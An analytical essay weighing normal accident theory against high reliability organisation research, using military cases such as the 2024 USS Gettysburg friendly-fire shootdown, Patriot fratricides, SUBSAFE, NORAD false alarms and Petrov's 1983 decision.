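# Operator mistakes in highly automated military systems: preventable errors or inevitable accidents

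## Two theories of accidents and what "inevitable" can mean

Air-defence batteries and warships rely on computers to detect aircraft and missiles, judge which are hostile, and aim and launch weapons at them. Occasionally a crew using such a system mistakenly attacks a civilian airliner or an aircraft from its own side, which soldiers call fratricide or friendly fire. Official investigators usually conclude that someone could have prevented the mistake. Some sociologists and defence analysts reply that armed forces must expect a few such mistakes from any system that is complex and leaves its crew little time to recover.

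Two verdicts on similar shootdowns show the disagreement. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two US Navy jets returning to their aircraft carrier and destroyed one of them. Navy investigators, whose findings were published a year later, called the shootdown "preventable" and found that sailors across the carrier's group had enough information and time to stop it, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Paul Scharre (2016) described the shootdowns of two friendly aircraft by American Patriot missile batteries during the 2003 invasion of Iraq as normal accidents, rare but inevitable once a complex system has seen enough use. Yet he also considered two of the failures behind the first shootdown preventable, one in the identification equipment and the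 other in the operators' trust in the machine. He applied both words to the same event, so they are probably not opposites.

### What the operator does

An operator is anyone who runs or supervises the system during use, including the commander who decides to fire. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of the Patriot. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes the operator's work as part of a cycle. Radar detects an object, and the computer classifies it and keeps a track, which is a record of its position, speed, height and presumed identity. People add information from other sources and judge whether the object is hostile. The decision to fire follows, and an operator can still abort the missile in flight. To judge identity, crews use identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a coded radio query to an aircraft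 and treats a correct reply as proof that it is friendly. The lack of a reply proves much less, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder does not answer either.

In the Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the weapon fires only if a person authorises it. Hawley calls this in-the-loop control, in which the computer supports the engagement but people make the key decisions. In automatic mode, the weapon fires unless a person stops it. This is on-the-loop, or supervisory, control, in which the operator sets goals, watches the machine and steps in when necessary. If a confused operator does nothing, the weapon therefore does not fire in semi-automatic mode but does in automatic mode.

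Semi-automatic mode protects friendly aircraft only if the person who authorises the shot checks the target first. People who work with reliable machines tend to follow the machine's advice without checking it enough, or to miss problems it doesn't report. Psychologists call this automation bias. An operator with this bias provides little protection, even though the shot still requires their approval.

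According to Hawley, armies use automatic mode because an engagement with a ballistic missile is too complex and too short for a person to take part in each step. He traces the Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American anti-missile system of the early 1970s whose designers expected it to fight a nuclear war at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, among more clutter and more ambiguous tracks, and he found its rules "brittle" there, meaning unreliable in unusual or unclear situations. He also objects that the automatic mode is mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence the engagement short of halting it.

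Scharre describes the difference in terms of the time between when a system starts to go wrong and when a person corrects it. A machine that stops for approval after each task gives the operator a chance to correct it before it does harm. If the machine continues on its own, the operator has to notice the fault, understand it and choose the right response during the engagement.

### Perrow's normal accidents

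The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. As Scharre recounts it, moisture from a leaking seal reached an unrelated system and shut down two pumps that fed cooling water to the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed in their line, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it was closed. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened to let off steam and then stuck open, and its indicator failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the open one. Meanwhile, they had cut back the emergency cooling, as they were trained to do, which made the damage worse.

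Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984, revised 1999), explains such events by two properties of a system. The first, interactive complexity, means that the system's parts can affect one another in sequences that operators neither expect nor readily understand. The parts may sit close together or share a power supply, or operators may be able to read their state only indirectly. In a linear system such as an assembly line, by contrast, everyone can see the effects of a stoppage in the middle. Perrow treats the difference as a matter of degree, because even in the most complex systems most interactions are planned and visible.

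Tight coupling means that one step follows another so quickly or rigidly that there is little slack for recovery. The process cannot wait, its steps come in a fixed order, and only one method reaches the goal. Spare people and equipment are scarce. Backups work only if designers planned them in advance, whereas the staff of a loosely coupled system can often improvise. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, and a university is complex but loosely coupled (another teacher can take the class). Perrow is concerned with systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, and his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* includes weapon systems among them. Semi-automatic mode loosens the coupling of an air-defence system at one point, since the launcher waits for a person, but the incoming missile, if there is one, still determines how quickly everything else must happen.

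The same entry separates two kinds of accident. In a component-failure accident, one part fails, or several fail in a sequence people can follow, and better maintenance, design or conduct would have prevented it. A system accident, Perrow's other name for a normal accident, needs several failures that interact in a way nobody foresaw. At Three Mile Island there were four, and the operators could have handled any one of them on its own. Component-failure accidents are far more frequent. *Normal Accidents* describes system accidents as "uncommon, even rare", and uses "normal" to refer to the character of the system, not to how often they happen.

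Perrow does not count the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the Bhopal gas leak, the Chernobyl explosion or the Exxon Valdez oil spill as normal accidents, because in each of them designers, managers and workers made large and avoidable mistakes. He writes that in the purest system accident, no one did anything seriously wrong. Scharre uses "normal accident" more broadly and includes Challenger. The difference matters for military cases, because a shootdown in which a crew used identification equipment that its commanders knew to be faulty might be a normal accident by Scharre's usage but a component-failure accident by Perrow's.

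Perrow is sceptical of "operator error", partly because of hindsight. In his 1981 article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, he observes that people often do not regard an action as an error until they understand the logic of the accident. He also suspects the motives of those who investigate. Owners and managers like what he calls a "discrete" accident, with one fault that they can correct. Two months after the accident, the builder of the Three Mile Island reactor gave such an account, saying that a valve had failed and the operators had then not followed correct procedure. If the operators are at fault, they can be replaced or better trained, and nobody has to overhaul the rest of the system.

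The best argument in *Accidents, Normal* is about method. Investigators who find conditions A and B before an accident blame A and B, but nobody examines the plants that had A and B and no accident. Similarly, we learn little about the cause of a shootdown from finding that the ship's crew was poorly trained, unless we also look at equally poorly trained crews that shot down nobody. This doesn't show that operators are blameless, but it does make "the operator erred" a weak place to end an inquiry.

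In Perrow's theory, complexity and tight coupling also require conflicting kinds of control. Tight coupling requires central control, because events move fast and only people at the top of the organisation see the whole system, but complexity requires local control, because only the people closest to the equipment can make sense of an unexpected interaction between small failures. Perrow thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for an organisation to be both centralised and decentralised. He therefore recommended redesigning the most dangerous systems, sharply reducing their scale, or closing them.

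### The high reliability view

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and Karl Weick are the researchers most closely associated with the opposing view. They wanted to know how some organisations run hazardous technology with very few serious accidents. The US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers became a favourite example.

The practices they credit include constant training, studying small failures before they can combine into large ones, and treating safety as a goal at every level, including those under pressure to get the job done. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024), a study of software in military accidents, adds deference to expertise, which means that the person who knows most about a problem has a strong say in it. Experienced people at the front line may even depart from some bureaucratic procedures when the situation requires it.

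Flexible authority is the reply to Perrow's dilemma. As Ding summarises the argument, a high reliability organisation can centralise decisions in one situation and decentralise them in another, so it does not have to do both at once. Whether this works in air defence depends on how fast authority can shift. A carrier's crew may have hours to adapt to a problem on the flight deck, but a watch team that believes a missile is approaching may have a minute or less, and anyone who doubts the target has to speak up and persuade the commander in that time.

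The Navy's own account of the Gettysburg shootdown closely follows this way of thinking. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown partly to a lack of joint training, cohesion across the carrier's group and "forceful backup", the naval term for the duty to challenge a colleague or superior who is making a mistake. An organisation can improve all three without changing the weapon.

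The two theories are hard to test against each other. Ten years without an accident is consistent with the high reliability view, but also with Perrow's, because he expects system accidents to be rare. After an accident, a defender of high reliability can always say that the organisation had let its standards slip. The details of particular cases are better evidence, especially whether people understood the weakness in advance and whether good practice could have dealt with it in the time available.

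### Three claims in one word

People who call an accident inevitable may mean that nobody could have stopped it, on the day or earlier. Perrow made this claim about Three Mile Island in 1981, but his own account of the warnings weakens it. In September 1977, operators at a similar plant in Ohio had also cut back emergency cooling at the wrong time. An engineer at Babcock and Wilcox, which built the reactor, wrote a memo urging the company to warn every plant with the same equipment. An engineer at another utility had separately described much of the sequence that later occurred. The proposed warning passed between offices, and the company sent it only after the accident, nineteen months after the memo.

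Perrow argues that the memo's importance was clear only in retrospect. Utilities sent the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year. The operators would have had to remember the right instruction among all the others and recognise that it applied to this accident. This is a good defence of the operators, but a less convincing one of the company, which sent the warning quickly once it saw the need.

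Ding uses a different test from Perrow's. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A software timing error had grown during long continuous operation. Specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without a restart. Ding concludes that the accident was not "normal", despite the system's complexity and tight coupling, because people understood the cause and had a remedy. Three Mile Island also looks doubtful as a normal accident by that standard. Perrow asks what operators could have understood at the time, while Ding asks what anyone connected with the system already knew. Perrow's test is fairer for judging a crew, but Ding's is more useful for deciding whether an accident was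 preventable.

A weaker claim is that some accident of this kind will happen given enough use. Perrow moves towards it in the encyclopedia entry, where he concedes that the company running Three Mile Island did not seem to have tried very hard, but argues that an accident would have come eventually even if it had. Let p be the chance that a system wrongly fires on a friendly or civilian aircraft in one encounter, and n the number of encounters. If p stays constant and the encounters are independent, the chance of at least one mistaken shot is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at one in a million, the chance is 63 percent over a million encounters and 95 percent over three million. Halving p is a real gain, but it only lowers the second figure to 78 percent.

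This arithmetic applies even to systems that are neither complex nor tightly coupled, such as a rifle with a worn safety catch. Perrow's theory adds reasons to think that p will be hard to lower. Designers cannot remove an interaction they have not imagined, and for the same reason, as Scharre notes, they often cannot estimate its probability beforehand. Extra safeguards also add parts that can interact. One of the four failures at Three Mile Island was in a newly installed safety device.

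The remaining claim is that prevention is possible but would require a military to give up more speed or protection than it is willing to lose. Perrow called accidents of this kind "calculated risk" accidents. His example was a 1973 ruling by American regulators that existing nuclear plants need not install a second emergency shutdown system, because the expense was prohibitive. He remarked that owners avoid admitting to such calculations because they would then be liable. An armed force could prevent nearly all mistaken shootdowns of friendly aircraft by forbidding its crews to fire without certain identification, but some of those crews would then be killed by missiles they had identified too late. When commanders choose a faster mode because of that danger, they accept some risk of fratricide, whether or not anyone writes it down, and calling the resulting accident inevitable leaves out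 that choice.

Once these claims are separated, "each accident was preventable" and "accidents will go on happening" can both be true. Some step might have stopped each accident, but that doesn't mean there is a practical set of steps, known in advance, that would stop them all. The Gettysburg's carrier group had four serious mishaps in under five months. Besides the shootdown, the carrier hit a merchant ship, lost a jet over the side during an evasive turn, and lost another when the gear that stops landing aircraft failed. U.S. Fleet Forces Command called the collision avoidable. Task & Purpose reported that investigators pointed to better communication in the case of one lost jet and to several missed chances to prevent the loss of the other. These findings may all be right, but none would have helped the admiral decide in November 2024 which of many possible failures to address first.

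The compatibility has a limit, though. If the same known weakness keeps causing accidents, that is evidence of neglect, or of a decision that the weakness was not worth fixing, and Perrow's theory does not excuse either. Four questions help to tell these situations apart in a particular case.

- What was the mistake? "Operator error" may cover a misread display, a correct reading of false data, an order that the system carried out in a way the operator did not intend, or a reasonable decision that turned out badly.
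- Who knew of the weakness beforehand? If nobody did, the case for a normal accident is strong. If engineers knew and the crew did not, the crew may be blameless and the accident preventable all the same.
- What would have stopped it, and at what cost? A remedy that was available to the crew in the last minute is different from one that needed five years and a new contract, and some remedies would have exposed the crew to a real attack.
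- Did the remedy hold? Training fades as people move on, and a correction aimed at the last accident may do little about the next. Perrow cites Scott Snook's study of two American fighters that shot down two helicopters on their own side in clear weather, after which the authorities took hundreds of remedial steps. He judged them largely irrelevant.

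## Aircraft carriers, submarines and nuclear warning centres: the military evidence for each theory

Much of the military evidence on the two theories comes from outside air defence. Researchers who think that good organisations can prevent serious accidents point to American aircraft carriers and the US Navy's submarine safety programme. Those who side with Perrow point to nuclear warning centres, where computers have several times given false warnings of attack. The warning centres are the closer comparison with air defence, because their staff must also decide within minutes whether something on a screen is real and hostile.

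### Carrier flight decks

For *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) followed the carriers Carl Vinson and Enterprise through training and across the Pacific under four captains. By the usual theory of organisations, these ships should have had many accidents, because their crews were young, half the officers left each year, and almost the whole crew changed about every forty months. Nobody on board knew every task needed to fly the aircraft safely, and the crew had never written down much of that knowledge.

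The researchers thought the constant turnover helped. Because new people kept arriving, nearly everyone was learning one job while teaching another, which discouraged complacency. Long-serving petty officers moved between similar ships and took their experience with them. These benefits depended on having enough time at sea before a deployment. When the Navy shortened one carrier's training period by two weeks to save money, the ship had to finish its training during a demanding exercise, and the researchers saw the risk increase.

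A carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but events on the flight deck move too fast for people to refer decisions upwards. Even the lowest-ranking sailor had the authority and the duty to stop flight operations on seeing a danger. Superiors might review the decision later, but they did not punish sailors for mistaken calls, and they often publicly praised those who were right. Officers planned the next day's flying largely by arguing with one another, and a senior officer settled the matter by direct order only when they reached an impasse. The same people went back to formal ranks for other work. High reliability researchers offer this flexible authority as an answer to Perrow's dilemma.

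Their most precise figures concern the arresting gear, the wires and braking engines that stop a landing jet. The crew must set each of four engines for the weight and speed of the incoming aircraft. If the setting is too heavy, the wire can pull the hook out of the jet, and if it is too light, the jet can roll off the end of the deck. Separate teams set the engines by hand in different compartments, two other stations repeat the settings, and up to a dozen people listen for mistakes. By April 1987 the Enterprise had made 250,000 arrested landings, or about a million settings, with no recorded loss of an aircraft because of a wrong setting. Experienced deck officers and chiefs thought that six or seven serious errors had occurred across the fleet in twenty years. From this the researchers estimated a rate of about one in a million settings. At 30,000 to 40,000 settings per deployment, a carrier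 would average one such error every 25 to 33 deployments or so.

The estimate relies on memory, and the Navy did not record wrong settings that someone corrected in time. So nobody can say how often the listeners caught an error, which would be the best measure of whether the cross-checking worked. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* makes a longer-term comparison, citing Navy figures of 776 naval aircraft destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015, but these are totals, not rates per flight. Carriers also gained angled decks and better landing aids over those decades, so culture cannot explain the whole decline.

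*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) raises a more important objection about the sailor who can stop a landing, which is that this sailor can only make the operation safer. The jet flies round again, usually through empty sky, so the sailor does not need to understand the wider situation. An air-defence operator who doubts a target often has no equally safe choice. Holding fire protects a friendly aircraft, but if the target is a missile, the operator's crew may die.

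### Submarines and SUBSAFE

On 10 April 1963 the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive with 129 people on board. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction. A pipe joint probably failed and let seawater into the engine room, and the crew could not reach the equipment needed to stop the flooding. Spray caused short circuits, which shut down the reactor and left the submarine without propulsion. The crew then tried to blow water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air system probably froze and blocked the pipes.

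That sequence looks like one of Perrow's system accidents, because a leak disabled the reactor and an unrelated fault disabled the means of escape. However, the shipyard already had evidence that the submarine might leak. During the Thresher's last maintenance period, inspectors had used a new ultrasonic test on 145 of about 3,000 brazed joints, on condition that the work did not delay the vessel. Fourteen percent of those tested were substandard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints in the whole submarine. Perrow would stress the interaction between the two faults, but the accident would count as preventable under Ding's test, which is based on what people already knew.

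The Navy created its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, less than two months later. The programme covers only the parts that keep water out and those that bring the submarine back to the surface if water gets in. Fire, weapons and the reactor come under other programmes. The Navy certifies the design, material, fabrication and testing of every part SUBSAFE covers. Workers must produce what Sullivan calls objective quality evidence, such as a signed weld form or the record of a pressure test. If the record is missing, the Navy will not certify the work, however good it may be. According to the Naval Sea Systems Command, which runs the programme, the Navy keeps these records for the life of the submarine, and they can trace a metal back to the quarry it came from.

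Certification continues after the submarine is delivered. Anyone who opens a certified system for repair starts a new set of records, and the people who authorise, perform and check the work all sign for it. Auditors examine individual submarines as well as the shipyards and offices that maintain them. The Navy also divides authority among three independent groups. Program managers look after cost and schedule, engineers set the technical standards, and a safety office audits compliance. A manager who is behind schedule therefore cannot waive a standard alone.

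Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost sixteen submarines to causes other than combat, an average of one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about thirteen more by the time of Sullivan's testimony. It lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. Orzalli, a retired admiral who had chaired the programme's oversight committee, reported that the Navy had still not lost a certified submarine after fifty years. Newer designs probably account for part of the improvement, since the earlier period includes submarines from the First World War, but it is hard to attribute such a large and long-lasting change to luck.

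SUBSAFE also went through a decline. In the mid-1980s, audits and a series of equipment failures led the Navy to order a review, which found that people had grown complacent after years of success and had begun to treat standards as goals instead of requirements. The Navy found the decline before it lost a submarine because it employed people to look for such problems.

Leveson and colleagues describe SUBSAFE as the only organisation they found that had given safety complete priority, with carrier landings in peacetime as a possible second. They attribute this to its narrow purpose. Flooding always ruins the mission, so safety and military success rarely conflict. SUBSAFE also checks equipment over months or years, before anyone's life depends on it. An air-defence force could copy these checks by refusing to send out a ship until someone had proved that its identification equipment worked.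 The programme would be much less useful to a crew that has a minute to interpret a track.

### The Truman's losses in 2025

The arresting gear that Rochlin and colleagues admired failed on the carrier Harry S. Truman on 6 May 2025. A wire parted as a fighter landed, and the jet went into the sea after its crew had ejected. The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* reported that investigators said the root cause was the failure of the ship's crew to install the proper clevis washer. AP (2025) explained that the washer should have held a large connecting pin in place. Without it, the pin worked its way out over at least 50 landings and sheared off.

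According to Task & Purpose, investigators found that the crew had reassembled the gear wrongly that morning, and that a sailor responsible for checking it had probably skipped the visual inspection that would have revealed the fault. The gear had too few sailors to run it, many of them barely understood how it worked, and tired crews cut corners. Rear Admiral Sean Bailey, who had commanded the carrier's group, called the loss "entirely preventable" and blamed leaders at every level for letting maintenance decline.

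In Perrow's terms this was a component-failure accident, since one missing part led to the loss through a sequence that was easy to follow. The safeguards that Rochlin and colleagues had described would not have caught it, because the dozen people who may be listening for a wrong engine setting cannot hear that a washer is missing. The accident supports the high reliability view that conduct matters, but it also shows how quickly good conduct can decline, even on the kind of ship that high reliability theorists treat as a model.

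The loss on 28 April is harder to classify. The Truman was turning to avoid a ballistic missile, and procedure required the crew to shut the hangar doors, but a fighter was in the way. Sailors had unfastened the jet to move it when the ship made an unannounced turn. The deck tilted, the brakes did not hold, and the jet rolled into the sea with its tow tractor. The crew normally scrubbed the deck every ten days, but constant flying had prevented this. SlashGear's *Investigation Shows How This US Aircraft Carrier Dumped A $60M Jet* adds that the Navy had not replaced the deck's non-skid coating since 2018.

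U.S. Fleet Forces Command found that all actions had followed standard procedures. It named brake failure as the main cause and poor communication as a contributing one. Several small problems combined under time pressure, much as Perrow describes, and the turn that exposed them was itself a defence against attack. Still, the remedy was a simple change to the crew's procedures, which now require communication that would probably have kept the jet tied down. Perrow could reply that nobody saw the need for this rule until a jet was lost.

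### False alarms in the American warning system

Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, described to the US Senate how the country watched for a Soviet attack. Satellites looked for the heat of rocket motors and ground radars tracked the missiles, so staff could check one kind of sensor against the other. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) analysed the data and sent its results to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers, and to the Pentagon's main and reserve command posts. SAC and the command posts also received some satellite and radar data directly.

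When a warning appeared, duty officers discussed it in a telephone conference. If they saw a possible threat, they brought in senior commanders for a threat assessment conference. The final type of conference, which nobody had ever called, would bring in the president. From January 1979 to June 1980 the duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences and another 147 about possible threats to North America, roughly one every four days. Four warnings reached the senior commanders. Two came from real objects, a decaying rocket body and a Soviet training launch, and the other two from faults inside the warning system.

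#### The alert of 9 November 1979

*NORAD False Alarm* (1979), by Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, includes Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter. A test scenario had entered NORAD's live display, which showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. The staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, so they started the alert procedure. Within about a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no missiles. The threat assessment conference dismissed the attack less than six minutes after the first alarm. Meanwhile, air-defence fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off.

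Accounts of the alert differ on how American forces responded and what caused it. Brown wrote that no American nuclear force had gone on higher alert, but the Union of Concerned Scientists later wrote that missile crews had done so and that bomber crews had boarded their aircraft. Brown's memo dates from the same month, but he was the official responsible for the system. The press reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, calls this a distortion because the false attack came from simulation software under test. Exactly how it entered the live system remained unclear. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*, the Pentagon's investigator said that his team had never reproduced the failure.

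The people in the command posts did well. The serious mistakes came earlier, when managers allowed staff to connect a test computer to the live system without warning everyone concerned. The Pentagon prohibited this after the alarm. Government auditors at the GAO had also warned the Air Force about serious problems with NORAD's computers and recommended replacing the main systems. The Air Force accepted the deficient system in September 1979, two months before the alarm. The GAO had not predicted that test data would appear as an attack, but its general warning makes it hard to call the episode a complete surprise.

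#### The alerts of June 1980

The next failure began with a faulty circuit in the equipment that put NORAD's results into messages. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) traced three incidents to this circuit. The one on 28 May lasted six seconds, and staff recognised it at once as an anomaly. High reliability researchers would treat such an incident as a valuable warning, but NORAD had only six days to learn from it before the next one.

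At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose staff saw no missiles, but SAC's duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared and the crews shut the engines down. Then SAC's display showed land-based missiles, and a little later the Pentagon's showed submarine-launched ones.

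According to Hart and Goldwater, the staff concluded within minutes that the data were wrong because the sensors had detected nothing, the apparent attack followed no sensible pattern, and it differed between command posts. The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, mainly to make sure that everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference automatically triggered other preparations. The airborne command post in the Pacific prepared for take-off, and it took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no attack.

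To test its communication lines, NORAD continuously sent the other posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The faulty circuit replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. NORAD could not see this because it had no display of what it was sending. On 6 June technicians ran the same equipment again to find the fault. They found it, but the false attack again reached SAC and the Pentagon, and bomber crews again started their engines. NORAD had changed the software after 3 June to recognise a repeat of the error, but the changed software did not identify it immediately. The staff did better the second time; the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) reported that they had dealt with the alarm without a threat assessment conference.

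Most of the remedies reduced complexity or added slack. NORAD changed the test message so it no longer resembled an attack, and it installed a display of its outgoing messages. SAC had told its duty officer to alert the bombers at any sign of attack, but it now required the officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's warning with the sensors' own data first. None of these changes required new technology, and designers could have made them before the alarms. Perrow's theory explains well why nobody noticed the weakness, but it does not show that the weakness was impossible to notice.

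GAO (1985) told Congress that a 46-cent chip and lax test procedures had caused the false warnings, and that correcting these and a problem with the facilities had cost more than $16 million. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* found that "false events" were still occurring, although NORAD had addressed the causes of the earlier ones.

Officials also disagreed about how dangerous the alarms had been. Hart and Goldwater saw no chance that the June alerts would have led to nuclear war, because only trained people could order a response. The Senate report describes people making each decision, although UPI (2019) has since written that the computers could order preparations for war on their own. GAO thought American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". But crews could shut down a bomber's engines after starting them, and the warning procedure left time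 to do so. A land-based Soviet missile needed about thirty minutes to reach the United States, although one from a submarine could arrive much sooner.

### Petrov and the Soviet alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet warning centre south of Moscow. The computer reported that satellites had detected the launch of one American missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that an American first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that the satellite system was new and he didn't fully trust it, and that ground radars had detected nothing. Investigators concluded that the satellite system had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

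Petrov's case was harder than the American ones. The American staff could see almost at once that working sensors contradicted the display. Petrov's warning came from the sensors themselves, and Soviet radars could not yet check it because missiles launched from the United States would still have been below their horizon. He had to rely mainly on his idea of what a real attack would look like. In interviews he said he had not been certain and suggested that another officer might have passed the warning on as genuine.

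High reliability researchers can cite Petrov as an expert who correctly overruled a machine. His own account supports them less well, because it suggests that the outcome depended on who was on duty, and a safe organisation should not depend on that. His main argument, that a real attack would involve many more missiles, would also have failed against a small attack. It would fail in air defence too, where a single missile is a plausible threat and an operator cannot dismiss a track because it is alone.

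### Sagan's test

Scott Sagan, an American political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose the American nuclear forces because they looked like a hard case for Perrow's theory. No accident had caused a nuclear explosion, and no false alarm had started a war. The forces also had many of the features that high reliability researchers recommend, including leaders who feared an accident, layers of backup, and intensive training.

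Sagan worked out what each theory predicted and searched historical records for near misses. If the high reliability view was right, backups should have made operations safer and organisations should have learned from their failures. If Perrow was right, backups should sometimes have caused failures, and conflicting interests should have prevented people from learning.

The documents contained many more near misses than the clean safety record suggested. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile launched from Cuba towards Florida. A satellite had come over the horizon while a tape simulating such an attack was running, and the operators mistook the combination for a launch. In 1979, test data again appeared at NORAD as an attack. In January 1968, a bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed near Thule in Greenland. Its crew had been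 monitoring the warning radar there so that commanders could tell an attack on the base from a broken communication link. If the bomber had hit the base, it could have cut off the radar and its backup at the same time, which would have looked much like a Soviet strike.

Sagan judged that Perrow's theory explained these events better. He added a political argument, that units hide or play down failures they might be blamed for, so the organisation learns less than it should. The official response in 1979 partly fits this. National Security Adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski told Carter that Brown considered the system "vindicated". Yet Brown also admitted to real concern and ordered corrections, and in 1980 NORAD changed its messages and SAC changed its instructions, so these organisations did learn something, though later than they should have.

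La Porte replied in a 1994 article, *A Strawman Speaks Up*, that his group had never offered a theory in which good organisation rules out serious accidents. He said the researchers had described how some unusual organisations behaved and asked what conditions made this possible. In his view, Sagan had turned these descriptions into an optimistic rival to Perrow's theory, when the two lines of research could complement each other. This is a fair defence, but if the high reliability researchers only describe successful organisations, an air-defence commander cannot learn from their work how much safer the same practices would make a battery.

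Near misses are also ambiguous evidence, as Leveson and colleagues observe about Sagan's cases, because a reader can see them as proof of either luck or effective defences. Counting successes does not settle the matter. American staff correctly resolved all 147 of the possible threats they evaluated in those eighteen months. If each evaluation had carried an independent 2 percent chance of a disastrous mistake, they would still have had about a 5 percent chance of making none. A 2 percent risk of disaster every four days would be intolerable, yet the record alone can barely exclude it.

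### Can either theory be proved wrong?

Perrow's theory predicts more system accidents where complexity and tight coupling are both high. Testing this requires measuring the two properties without looking at the accidents. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred a system's properties partly from a rough idea of how often it failed. That would make his argument circular.

Leveson and colleagues object that Perrow's classification also predicts accidents poorly. He placed aircraft and nuclear weapons among the complex, tightly coupled systems, but airliners have few accidents and no nuclear weapon has gone off by accident. He placed manufacturing and mining lower, though chemical plants have many accidents and mining has always been dangerous. Perrow's best answer is that miners mostly die in component-failure accidents, which his theory does not claim to explain, but this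 leaves very few events on which to test the theory. As Leveson and colleagues point out, his definitions separate component-failure accidents from system accidents only by whether someone could have anticipated the sequence of failures, and people usually argue about that afterwards.

Another criticism is that Perrow classified whole industries rather than individual designs. Engineers can build two nuclear plants, or two air-defence systems, with different amounts of complexity and coupling. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and wide gaps between aircraft. It therefore cannot show that good organisation overcomes tight coupling, although high reliability researchers cited it as evidence of this. Carriers in peacetime cannot show it either, because they can delay landings or send aircraft elsewhere.

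In *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999), the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins made the related criticism that Perrow's ideas were too vague to measure and applied to only a few accidents. In a later article he questioned whether Three Mile Island itself was a normal accident, since poor management and ignored warnings seemed to explain it well enough. The delayed Babcock and Wilcox memo supports his view. Perrow's defence is that one warning is hard to pick out among thousands, but that would be true of a simple system too.

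Frederick Wolf tried to answer the complaint about measurement with a study of American oil refineries, published in 2001. He measured each plant's complexity from features of its process and compared this with its record of hazardous releases. The more complex refineries tended to have more releases, as Perrow would expect. This is better evidence than a list of famous disasters because it includes plants that had few accidents. But it does not quite isolate Perrow's mechanism. A complex refinery usually has more pipes and valves, so it would leak more often even if every leak were a simple component failure. A stronger test would count only the releases in which several failures interacted.

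High reliability researchers chose organisations with good records and described their practices. As Leveson and colleagues note, this cannot show that the practices caused the good records, because organisations with poor records may have done the same things. Perrow found the same mistake in accident investigations, which looked only at failures. The high reliability studies were also narrower than people often assume. According to *Organizing for Reliability*, they covered only parts of larger organisations, such as a carrier's flight operations but not its navigation or weapons handling. A good record on the flight deck is therefore weak evidence of how well the same ship would identify aircraft.

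Leveson and colleagues also criticise both sides for confusing reliability with safety. A reliable part does what its designers specified, but a system of reliable parts can still be dangerous. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander probably crashed because its software mistook a normal signal from the unfolding legs for a landing and shut down the engines. Every part had worked as specified, and more backups would not have helped because the mistake was in the design. Leveson and colleagues propose that engineers instead list the conditions that must always hold and identify who or what enforces each one. One of their examples is that pilots in a combat zone must be able to tell hostile targets from friendly ones.

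This is more useful for investigating a shootdown than either of the older theories, because it leads to specific questions about equipment, training and command. It does not settle whether accidents are inevitable, however, because, as Perrow argued, nobody can list a condition they have not thought of. A single case is unlikely to disprove either of the older theories, but it can disprove some of their narrower claims. SUBSAFE is strong evidence against the idea that organisations cannot maintain strict discipline for decades. The Pacific command post's take-off shows that safety procedures can produce dangerous actions.

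### From peacetime to combat

The Navy studies took place in peacetime, when a captain could usually cancel flying in bad weather without serious consequences. Leveson and colleagues argue that safety and the mission hardly conflicted, because the aim of the exercises was to launch and recover aircraft safely. In war, a carrier also has to hit targets on time. Rochlin and colleagues acknowledge that the balance between safety and effectiveness changes in wartime. They also describe the Navy as a "can-do" organisation that is reluctant to admit it is not ready.

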